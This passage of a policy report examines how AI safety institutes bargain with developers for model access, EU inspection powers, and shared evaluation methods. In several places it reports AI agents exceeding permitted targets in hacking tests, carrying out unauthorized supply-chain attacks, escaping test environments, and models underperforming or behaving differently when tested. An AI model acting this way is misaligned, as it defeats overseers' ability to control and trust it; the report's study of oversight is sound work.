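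The two controllers can also restrain each other. Developers don't always act alike, and the White House can't easily stop a company from wanting to cooperate. OpenAI's offer in May gave the Commission an example to cite to Anthropic, and Regnier did so publicly, calling it an ideal outcome for the other talks. If the Telegraph's account is right, lobbying by one allied minister was enough to undo the September request within weeks. Institutes might achieve more by negotiating together.

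### Whether dependence has softened AISI's reports

AISI tests models under voluntary agreements, so it has a reason to soften its findings about the companies that give it access. None of the accounts of the 2026 disputes alleges that it did, but they were mostly about who got access and did not examine how AISI wrote its reports.

AISI has published many findings that developers would not have wanted to read. In December 2025 it reported finding universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, it also said that some safeguards were far stronger than others, usually because the company had put more effort and money into them. In February 2026 it described an automated way of defeating the best-defended systems.

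AISI also named the models that went beyond their permitted targets in its July hacking tests. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that unauthorized actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, and that AISI attributed most of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and some to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberScoop reports that AISI accepted part of the blame.

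On 28 September, four days after Politico reported the White House's request, AISI published another unwelcome result. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, which is some evidence that an institute doesn't automatically lose access after publishing a critical report. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 doesn't look like a punishment either, because it affected every organization outside the United States.

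Reports that a model is exceptionally good at hacking, such as the *Zero Energy* results, are weaker evidence of AISI's independence than reports about failed safeguards or disobedient agents. Such a finding may alarm the public, but it can also impress customers. AISI was still careful in how it presented the results. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* explains that AISI listed limits that made the test easier than a real attack, such as the absence of human defenders and a mistake in the network's setup. AISI also said that the models' true abilities probably exceeded what it had described.

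Developers can welcome criticism that helps them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's testers could combine these with another technique to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI presented this as a success of voluntary cooperation. Such reports help the company, so an institute's access is probably safest when it finds problems the company can fix. A finding that a model should not go on sale at all would strain the relationship much more.

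Even when an institute publishes criticism, readers can't tell whether it softened its findings, because they don't see what it left out, delayed or reworded. Comparing AISI's drafts with its final reports would be a better check, as would comparing how it describes models it needs permission to test with how it describes open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI's public record shows that it is willing to embarrass developers, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have been more critical with guaranteed access.

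### What the Commission can now demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose AI models instead of asking for it. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model if the developer's answers are not enough to show whether it is obeying the law, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. When it demands access, the Commission must state its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million.

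The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. The Commission may demand the same access as the company's own employees have, or more, and the company must not impose restrictions that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also make the company stop logging what the evaluators do, so that it can't see which weaknesses they are looking for.

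In urgent cases the Commission can order a company to keep a model off the European market before formal proceedings begin, if it sees a likely breach of the law and a risk of serious harm. It can therefore act on a finding without the developer's permission to publish it, while AISI has no comparable power.

When the Commission appoints outside experts, the regulation also requires it to consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they had contracts with any developer during at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. But METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and most other leading evaluators have recently worked with developers, so a strict reading of this rule would leave the Commission with few experienced candidates. It can instead appoint members of its own scientific panel, which includes the AI researcher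 Yoshua Bengio.

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some about security and outside testing, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In early November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She told reporters that such requests always come first and that investigations could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

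Its power is weakest before a model goes on sale. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before release, and some lawyers doubt that it covers the escaped agents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an unnamed Commission official argues that the law applies once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. EU guidelines also count some internal use of a model as selling it, for example when a service offered in Europe depends on it. Developers could challenge either interpretation in court.

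The threat to bar a model from the market also has little force if the American government has already kept the model from Europeans. Mythos 5.1 went only to American organizations, so the Commission may have had no legal claim to examine it. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 through negotiation, even though the new powers had taken effect more than a month earlier. The powers may have helped the Commission in those talks, although its spokesman credited "constructive engagement".

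At least one regulator in the network, the EU's AI Office, can test models on sale in Europe, and a developer can't lawfully exclude it for writing a harsh report. But the office needs people with the skills to do the testing. If it can't hire enough of them, it will have to rely on outside experts from the same small field that the other regulators draw on.

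## Joint or separate bargaining for model access

Most AI institutes have to ask developers for access, and each usually does so alone. Microsoft, for instance, has its own agreement with AISI, which covers research into dangerous capabilities and safeguards, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. If institutes negotiated together, a developer could not play one off against another. But sharing a negotiator would add another way for them all to be captured at once.

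### What a refusal costs the developer

A party's leverage in a negotiation is what the other side loses if that party walks away. An institute offers a developer free expert testing, early warning of flaws and some credibility with the public. In return it wants good terms, such as more time for testing and a version of the model without safeguards. If another institute offers nearly the same benefits, the developer loses little by refusing those terms.

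Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, studied the same problem among workers. In their model, a firm bargains with two groups of workers, who first decide whether to form one union or two. They form one union if the groups are substitutes and two if they are complements. Two crews that can run the same machine are substitutes, because the firm can keep the machine running with one crew while the other strikes. An airline's pilots and mechanics are complements, because a strike by either group grounds the planes.

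The same reasoning applies to two institutes that want access to a developer's model. Suppose each negotiation splits the gain from a deal equally, and the institutes take their share as better terms.

If one institute's cooperation is worth 10 to the developer and both institutes' cooperation is worth 12, each adds only 2 once the other has agreed. If they bargain separately and each splits that gain evenly with the developer, each wins terms worth 1. If they bargain jointly, the developer stands to lose all 12 if they refuse, so an even split gives the institutes terms worth 6 in total.

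Now suppose the developer needs both institutes, so one alone is worth nothing. Either institute can destroy the whole 12 by refusing, so each gets 6 in separate talks. In joint talks they get only 6 in total, because together they can make only one threat to the whole deal instead of two.

| How the institutes relate | Value of one alone | Value of both | Total won in separate talks | Total won in joint talks |
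|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close substitutes | 10 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated | 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Both indispensable | 0 | 12 | 12 | 6 |

Joint bargaining therefore benefits the institutes when one institute alone provides more than half of what both provide. The 12 in the last row is extreme because it leaves the developer with nothing. It assumes that the developer must keep its promises to one institute even if the other refuses. If those promises lapse when the other refuses, each institute gets 4 in separate talks, still more than the 3 it would get from a joint deal.

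These figures also assume that an institute gains nothing from access except the better terms it negotiates. An institute would usually rather test a model on poor terms than not at all, and the developer knows this. If each of the two institutes that are close substitutes values even the poorest access at 2, neither can win any improvement alone, but together they would still win improvements worth 4.

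### Voluntary testing and the European market

Institutes that test by agreement look more like substitutes than complements. When Scale AI, an American company that builds tests for AI models, announced its partnership with the American institute, it said that developers could test a model once and share the results with institutes around the world. This is a sales pitch, but it shows why a developer might see little need for a second or third government tester.

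The institutes are not perfect substitutes, though. The think tank CEPA points out that institutes have national security information that developers lack, and one government's secrets may differ from another's. OpenAI and Anthropic have both worked with the British and American institutes, and UK AISI says the companies provided access to non-public tools and details of their safeguards. They probably would not have worked with both institutes if the second had added nothing, although they may also have wanted good relations with both governments.

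When institutes can substitute for one another, bargaining jointly gains them little unless nearly all of them take part. Suppose the example includes a third institute, and all three together are worth 13 to the developer. If all three negotiate jointly, they win 6.5. If only two do, the developer can fall back on the third, which is worth 10 alone. The pair's refusal then deprives the developer of only 3, so the pair wins 1.5. A pact between European and Asian institutes would have the same weakness if developers could still turn to the American institute, or to private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research.

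The EU's AI Office is in a different position, because no other institute can give a developer access to the European market. The office doesn't approve models in advance, but the Commission can keep one off the market. Joining a coalition would add little to the office's leverage. If European sales are worth 10 to a developer, AISI's cooperation is worth 2, and each negotiation splits the value evenly, the office gets 5 and AISI gets 1 in separate talks. Jointly they still get 6, and if they shared it equally, the office would get 3, which is 2 less than it gets alone.

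Joint talks would reduce the total if the developer needed consent from two parties for the same sale. When the White House restricts exports of a model, the developer must both get its consent and comply with EU law to sell the model in Europe. But the American government is unlikely to bargain on the institutes' side.

For models that a developer isn't selling in Europe, the office has little more leverage than AISI does, and the two could gain from asking for access together.

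An institute can also improve its bargaining position on its own by becoming harder to replace. If AISI had tests that nobody else could run, so that the developer would lose 6 instead of 2 without it, AISI would get 3 by bargaining alone, the same as its half of the joint deal. Using different methods from everyone else's would then improve both its terms and its chance of finding what others miss.

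### A promise not to abandon a critical institute

The risk of capture depends less on how good the terms are than on whether a developer can punish an institute for an unwelcome report. When institutes are close substitutes, the developer loses little by punishing one. In the example, the developer keeps 10 after granting each institute terms worth 1. If it drops one institute and the other's terms stay the same, it keeps 9, so it gives up only 1 to frighten an institute into softer reports.

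The institutes could change this without negotiating jointly about anything else. Each could promise to stop cooperating if the developer dropped the other for publishing criticism. The developer would then lose all 10 if it punished either institute.

It would be hard to prove why a developer withdrew access. The developer could cite security or a tight release schedule, and an institute that wanted to keep its own access would have a strong incentive to accept that explanation. The promise would be easier to enforce if developers had to give each institute a minimum level of access, so that withdrawing it triggered the response whatever the reason.

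### Objections to bargaining together

If the institutes bargained jointly, a developer that wanted bad terms for all of them would have to win over only their negotiator, with far less risk of exposure than if it approached each institute. The institutes could limit the damage by letting the negotiator settle only the terms of access, while each institute ran its own tests and published its own findings. A captured negotiator could still leave them all with too little time or information, but could not soften their reports. Publishing the agreement would also let outsiders see whether the terms were weak.

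With joint bargaining, one failed negotiation can also shut out every institute. In the earlier example of four institutes that each missed 20% of models for unrelated reasons, all four missed the same one only 0.16% of the time. If joint bargaining cut refusals to 5%, each institute would see more models, but all four would miss the same one about 30 times as often. Under the any-alarm rule, that harm could outweigh the benefit of wider access. A deadline after which each institute may negotiate alone would reduce the risk but would also encourage the developer to wait.

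Institutes might not carry out a joint refusal to test a model, because the public would lose the tests. A government might find it easier to announce that a model was untested or to stop its own departments from buying it.

Developers may fear that shared access would spread their secrets. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and that companies might stop volunteering information to an institute that shares it too widely. The paper therefore recommends that the British and American institutes not share access to unreleased models, or test results for those models, with the Network by default, though they might share either with particular allies.

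*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AISI and the AI Office. It suggests that they jointly test models already on sale, but separately conduct tests that need sensitive information or special access. The two bodies could still negotiate together for a common agreement that gives each its own access, perhaps on the developer's computers, and forbids either to pass anything on. The developer would have to trust more bodies, but no body would have to trust another with its secrets.

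The developer's home government can also overrule any access agreement, whether countries negotiated it jointly or separately. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users, less than two weeks after the company announced that it was extending access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

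Defenders of joint bargaining can reply that governments would then also have to negotiate with Washington, and that a group would have more to offer. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply memory chips and chipmaking equipment that American companies need. Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend that some countries use this kind of leverage to keep their access to AI.

Brookings is more cautious. It argues that these countries should not use their exports as leverage, because Washington could retaliate by attaching conditions to chip sales or by using security relationships to discourage coalition members. It also cites a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters, about Pax Silica, an American-led AI supply-chain initiative that includes Japan, South Korea and the EU. Under the draft, members cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters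 could not establish whether the department would send the letter, which appeared to be aimed at a Chinese initiative, but the wording could also cover an alliance of institutes that bargained against American policy.

The Network would be poorly suited to organizing a joint refusal. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) described the Network as deciding by consensus or relying on voluntary participation by default, and noted that consensus makes collective action difficult. The American institute could block a refusal that required every member's agreement, while a developer facing a voluntary one could turn to any members that opted out. CSIS also warned that institutes may face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models.

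### Proposals for pooled access

Institutes do not appear to have any public agreement to negotiate access together, though they could have a confidential one. The closest arrangement is the April 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* says they agreed to test models jointly and "share model access". But sharing access helps only when the partner that has it is free to pass it on. The agreement did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, when American organizations already had the model.

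Later cooperation has mostly concerned methods and findings. AISI says its May 2026 agreement with Australia's institute covers best practice in evaluation and shared research. In April, Reuters reported that Britain planned to work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada, after AISI's tests of Mythos attracted other governments' interest.

The more ambitious proposals come from writers on "middle powers", countries with large economies but without the leading AI companies. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that these countries make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release safety tests and independent audits. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes their proposal, which also includes shared testing facilities.

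A common audit requirement could work where separate ones would fail. Suppose two countries' markets are each worth 6 to a developer and an audit would cost it 10. If only one country demanded the audit, the developer would do better to leave that market. If both demanded the same audit, it would do better to comply. But the two countries would have to accept a single audit and would then share its blind spots.

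Other writers want middle powers to have an alternative to American models. ECFR's *Capability club* proposes that the EU lead a group of countries, including Britain, Canada, India and Japan, whose first aim would be guaranteed access to advanced AI and which would share the cost of developing their own. *Digital swing states*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, argues that a group able to switch to open-weight models could demand better terms from the superpowers. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes that a coalition fund a shared open model one or two steps behind the best.

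These ideas would do more for countries that want to use AI than for those that want to test it. A hospital that loses access to an American model may be able to manage with a slightly weaker one, but a tester can't switch, because examining a different model wouldn't show whether the American one is dangerous. Testers could benefit indirectly if governments made testing rights a condition of buying a developer's products.

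*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Chatham House, 2026) recommends separate deals, in which countries offer AI companies specialized capabilities in return for guaranteed long-term access to their models. Such a deal could make a country harder to replace, but it could also make its government reluctant to offend the company. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra makes a related objection to European plans for closer integration with American developers, calling them "a recipe for further capture". By capture she means economic dependence rather than biased regulation.

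### What joint medicine purchasing suggests

Governments have more experience buying medicines together. In June 2020 the EU's member states agreed that the Commission would negotiate Covid-19 vaccine contracts for all of them, and that they would not hold parallel talks with the same manufacturers. When vaccines were scarce, a company could sell one country's doses to another. The countries were therefore substitutes as buyers, and the agreement stopped them from outbidding one another.

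Britain bought its vaccines alone, through a Vaccine Taskforce, and vaccinated people faster than the EU in early 2021, though its regulator had also approved the first vaccines sooner. According to British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, the British government intends to copy the taskforce for AI. British Progress wants the new body to make Britain's continued access to models benefit both Washington and the developers.

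The EU's purchase also showed the danger of relying on one negotiator. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reportedly exchanged text messages with Pfizer's chief executive before the Commission agreed to buy up to 1.8 billion doses. In May 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decision to refuse the *New York Times* access to the messages. The ruling was about transparency and did not find that the messages had affected the contract, but they had raised doubts about a purchase made for 27 countries.

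Unlike AI institutes, medicine buyers can offer the manufacturer money, but their joint talks can still fail. In 2017 Belgium and the Netherlands negotiated together for Orkambi, a cystic fibrosis drug, and could not agree on a price with its maker. The Netherlands then made its own deal. In 2018 the two countries reached a joint agreement on Spinraza, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease.

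## Shared evaluation methods

An institute with access to a model still has to choose how to test it. If all institutes use the same test, anyone can compare their results, and one institute's mistake will stand out. But a flaw in the test would mislead all of them. The Network spends most of its effort on agreeing on methods, and its joint exercises offer some evidence of how useful and how risky common methods are.

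### The Network's three joint exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | The US, the UK and Singapore ran the tests | Singapore, Japan and the UK led; Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, and the US helped with analysis | Singapore and the UK led; Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea took part |
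| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four unnamed models |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general multilingual questions | Requests involving crime, privacy and copyright; attempts to defeat safeguards; hacking | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking |

The first exercise shows most clearly how far testers can differ. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that Singapore scored the model at 89.9% on a set of school mathematics problems, while the American institute scored it at 96.4%, although both had shown it the same eight worked examples. The Singaporean, American and UK institutes exchanged code and records and read the model's answers together. They found that their software extracted final answers differently and allowed answers of different lengths. After the repairs, Singapore's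 score rose to 96.2%, close to the UK's 94.8%.

On the reading test, the UK's score was 73.3%, Singapore's 77.5% and the American institute's 82.7%. This time the gap arose because the Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions.

The mathematics result supports both sides of the argument about common methods. The institutes noticed the problem because they had set up the test separately and got different answers. They could trace it because they shared their records. If all three had used Singapore's original setup, they would have agreed on a score about six points too low.

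For the hacking tests of February 2025, members agreed on their prompts in advance and the UK ran the tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time afterwards. This arrangement also removed the kind of disagreement that had exposed the error in November.

Members divided the language tests differently. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and the other institutes judged the answers in languages their staff knew. Australia and Japan also repeated the Chinese and Japanese tests on their own systems. Local reviewers caught problems that a central tester could easily miss. For example, one copyright question involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*,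 and Canada's reviewers pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016.

None of the exercises was meant to determine whether a model was dangerous. The first used tests that members thought the latest models had probably mastered already, and the reports on the later exercises omit which model got which score. The exercises show that institutes can work together and find each other's technical mistakes, which is easier than exposing a developer that wants to hide something.

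### What members agreed in 2026

The February 2026 consensus has eight principles. Besides the ones about purpose, repeatability and uncertainty, members agreed that evaluators should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, and report each test separately. They also agreed that headline findings should make sense to non-specialists. Two institutes could follow all eight principles and still ask a model entirely different questions.

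Members left five questions open, including whether a test needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm, and what evaluators should do first when short of time and money.

The guidance that followed in July 2026 is more specific. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* covers automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. It is for evaluators who use existing tests, and it asks them to:

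- apply the same scoring rules and graders to every model they compare;
- refine their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another;
- keep full records of the model's inputs and outputs and the settings they used;
- compare an AI grader's marks with human judgements on a sample of answers;
- report any sign that a model has said it is being tested.

The guidance does not cover how to build a new test or interpret the results. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, AI agents, a model's tendency to misbehave, and how much a model helps people carry out a task. An institute looking for catastrophic risks would need most of these. Members can therefore still investigate the most serious dangers in their own ways, although AISI reports that they plan to work on guidance for testing agents next.

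### What common methods make possible

Institutes that use different tests, like OpenAI's four assessors, can cover more ground but can't easily check each other's results. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published results from "separate but complementary tests" of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). A common method lets a second institute repeat the work and makes it harder for a developer to dismiss a result as one tester's quirk.

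Shared methods also make it harder for developers to shop for an easy test. In the first exercise, the same model's reading score varied by more than nine points depending on the tester's instructions. A developer that wanted its model's hacking ability to look modest could choose an institute that used basic instructions and allowed few attempts. If every institute had to try equally hard to bring out the model's abilities, the developer would gain nothing from that choice. The Network's guidance only partly achieves this, because it lets evaluators vary their prompts to suit what they want to learn, provided they record what they did.

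Good records also help people outside the institutes find errors. In the July 2025 exercise, testers varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, states that higher temperatures made Model F less accurate and hardly affected Model E. The full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), states the reverse. The error is minor, but readers can find it only because the institutes published both accounts.

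### How a flawed test misled its users

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model must change a project's code so that the code passes automated tests. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 as an improved version of an earlier one, and AI companies came to report their scores on it whenever they launched a leading model.

In February 2026 OpenAI advised everyone to stop using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had checks that rejected correct solutions. Some checks accepted only one way of writing the code, and others required functions that the task didn't mention.

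The audit covered only problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Such a sample is likely to include problems with faulty checks, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the full set, although The Decoder reported it as if it did. The audit shows that at least 16% of the 500 problems were faulty. The unaudited problems may include more, but o3 solved them consistently, so their checks must accept at least some solutions.

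The same faulty problems lowered scores no matter who ran the test. Additional institutes running it would have confirmed the first institute's result without making it more accurate. Knight and Leveson found the same pattern in software, except that here the shared fault was in the test.

The audit also found an error in the opposite direction, which made models look better at programming than they were. The problems came from public code, so AI companies had probably included the solutions in their training data. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the original repairs from memory. The two errors may not cancel out.

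OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it soon had similar problems. OpenAI reported that the best models' success rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company then audited that set too, found roughly 30% of its tasks faulty and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder reported that another organization had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

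A popular test attracts more scrutiny than an obscure one, and users of both sets eventually learned about the faults, though this took 18 months for SWE-bench Verified. That set measures programming skill rather than danger, and the audit does not show that it led any institute to a wrong conclusion about safety. A shared test for weapons knowledge would probably get less outside scrutiny, because evaluators have good reason to keep its questions secret.

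### Training for a known test

Developers can also deliberately train a model on a test. If the test measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, learning the expected answers will make it look safer than it is. A developer that knows all institutes use the same questions has to prepare for only one set.

Keeping the questions private helps, and the Network's guidance recommends considering it. But leaks are more likely, and do more harm, when institutes share a set of questions. If each of ten institutes had a 5% chance of leaking the shared questions each year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%, and a single leak would spoil the test for all ten. A leak would usually spoil only one institute's test if they all used different questions. Institutes also reveal their questions whenever they test a model on the developer's computers, unless they can forbid logging,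 as the European Commission can.

Keeping tests secret may not be enough to make their scores reliable, even if nothing leaks. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which six AI companies competed on 13 benchmarks. Hiding the test questions and how much each skill counted brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but moved them further from it on a few. The paper presents the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so it doesn't show how well institutes' private tests would work in practice.

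### AI graders that make similar mistakes

Evaluators increasingly use AI models to grade other models' answers, because having people read them all would be too slow and expensive. The Network compared such graders with human reviewers in its second and third exercises. In February 2025, the grader and the reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In the most common type of disagreement, the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the grader accepted the answer.

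The July 2025 exercise involved agents, whose behaviour is harder to judge. On average, one AI grader disagreed with human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%. Both were more lenient than the reviewers in most languages, so a second AI grader would often have repeated the first one's mistake. If every institute used such graders without human checks, a model that had learned to add a warning to its harmful answers could get better marks from every institute.

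Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated, so the researchers had to remove the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, they exceed chance by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity of 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by using the probability that each model gave to each answer and by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

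Researchers had nine AI models grade the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Each grader gave higher marks to models that resembled it, and the correlation between resemblance and marks averaged 0.84. Some of this preference was deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate graders. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65. One grader made by the Chinese company Alibaba marked a smaller Alibaba model 71% correct and a Meta model 67% correct, although the Meta model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test, against the Alibaba model's 41%.

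In the February 2025 exercise, members had chosen a grader from outside the families of the models under test, to avoid favouritism. These results suggest that this precaution is useful but incomplete, since a grader can also favour a similar model from another company.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that trend has continued, institutes that choose different graders will gain less independence than they expect. But the models are now old, and the researchers measured similarity using multiple-choice questions and did not establish that it causes the favouritism. Their graders also had no correct answers to consult, whereas the Network's guidance recommends detailed marking instructions and human checks.

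### When a model recognizes a test

A model may behave differently if its instructions suggest that it is being tested. In the July 2025 exercise, an agent asked to create a false identity and apply for an American social security number complied, but described the task as a simulation and warned against misuse. Among the English tasks, Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases for one model and five for the other. Recognizing the test may have made these agents look more dangerous than they would have been in real use, because they could have refused a request they believed was genuine.

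Evaluators worry more about the opposite reaction. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report cited evidence that some models were starting to underperform in safety tests. A model could also behave well only when it detects signs that it is being checked. According to the Network's guidance, a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, and no settled way to measure this exists yet.

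If ten institutes shared one simulated test environment, a model that had learned to recognize its oddities would recognize all ten tests. In the July exercise, for example, the agents used simulated tools, and a simulated version of the code-sharing site GitHub did not support some common search commands. Ten different simulations would be harder to learn, although models might still notice something that all artificial tests have in common. The exercise did not compare shared and varied simulations, so how much variety would help is unknown.

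### Sharing test questions and sharing reporting standards

The word "method" covers several things that institutes can share, and they carry different risks.

| What institutes share | Main benefit | What a flaw would do |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting standard | Others can repeat and dispute a result | Leave the same detail out of every report |
| Testing software | Fewer mistakes in each institute's own code | Distort every result produced with it |
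| Test questions | Direct comparison between institutes | Hide the same danger from everyone, or spoil every test if the questions leak |
| AI grader | Consistent marks | Misjudge the same answers everywhere |

A reporting standard carries the least risk, because institutes that describe their work in the same way can still look for different dangers. It is also needed, because NIST says evaluators of AI systems often do not state precisely what they measured. According to AISI, Canada's institute has proposed a similar division, in which evaluators would publish a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive questions and ways of defeating safeguards.

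Shared test questions carry the most risk, but institutes need some. If each institute used only its own, nobody could tell whether a difference in scores came from the models or from the tests.

Institutes can share software without running the same tests. The Network's guidance recommends two free programs, Inspect from UK AISI and Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which run whatever test an evaluator chooses. Using both also gave members a cross-check in the first exercise. But faults in a shared setup can affect many tasks. In the July 2025 hacking tests, agents ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, and UK AISI acknowledges that this may have led testers to underestimate the agents' abilities.

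### Who writes the methods

A few institutes do much of the Network's technical work. Singapore and the UK led most of the joint testing, and the 2026 guidance builds on a NIST draft. NIST says that the February consensus reflects many of CAISI's efforts. The hacking tests in the July 2025 exercise used CAISI's version of Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges, although the Network does not list CAISI as a participant in that exercise.

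Developers also contribute to shared evaluation methods. They joined the discussions in San Diego and Seoul, and CAISI says it works on measurement "in close concert with industry". Of the 699 English prompts in the February 2025 language tests, 251 came from a set Meta created and 400 from MLCommons, a consortium whose members include AI companies. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, later discredited it and proposed its successor.

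Developers' involvement is useful because they know how their models fail, and OpenAI's audits exposed faults that had misled the whole field. But developers also have an interest in which tests stay in use. The Decoder pointed out that a test whose answers have leaked can inflate the scores of a company's rivals, which gives the company a commercial reason to discredit it. This is a reason for others to check OpenAI's findings, though it doesn't make them wrong.

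Some of the expertise comes from outside the developers and the leading institutes. For the July 2025 exercise, Australia drew on researchers from five organizations, including the national science agency's Data61 and the University of New South Wales (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). Civil society groups also attended the Seoul meeting.

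If a developer persuaded NIST to weaken a draft, the change could reach evaluators in ten countries. There is no published evidence that this has happened, and the Network gives some advice that is inconvenient for developers, such as keeping test questions private and working hard to bring out a model's full abilities. CAISI released its draft for public comment, so researchers could compare companies' requests with the changes in the final version.

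## Whether rivalry between states makes their regulators independent

China does not belong to the Network, so a weakened NIST draft would not automatically reach its testers. This separation is the basis of another argument for divided oversight, that rival states give the most reliable second opinion. No developer or funder has leverage over Washington, Brussels and Beijing at once, and each government can gain from exposing a fault in another's technology. China, for example, had little reason to protect Boeing, and it grounded the 737 MAX two days before the United States did.

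The argument works only if rivals share few of the inputs through which one influence could reach them all. They must also be able to examine each other's models, and others must believe their reports.

### China's AI safety bodies

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has the most power over Chinese developers. A company must register a chatbot with the agency and complete a safety assessment before offering the chatbot to the public. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from the national standards committee TC260, lists 31 risks that the assessment should cover. Violations of "core socialist values" come first, ahead of discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringements of people's rights. Companies must keep at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable.

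TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which the committee updated in September 2025, is closer to the concerns of Western institutes. It covers the loss of human control over AI and the misuse of AI to make weapons, but it is advice rather than law.

China's nearest equivalent to AISI in name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University. At the time, it mainly represented China in international discussions.

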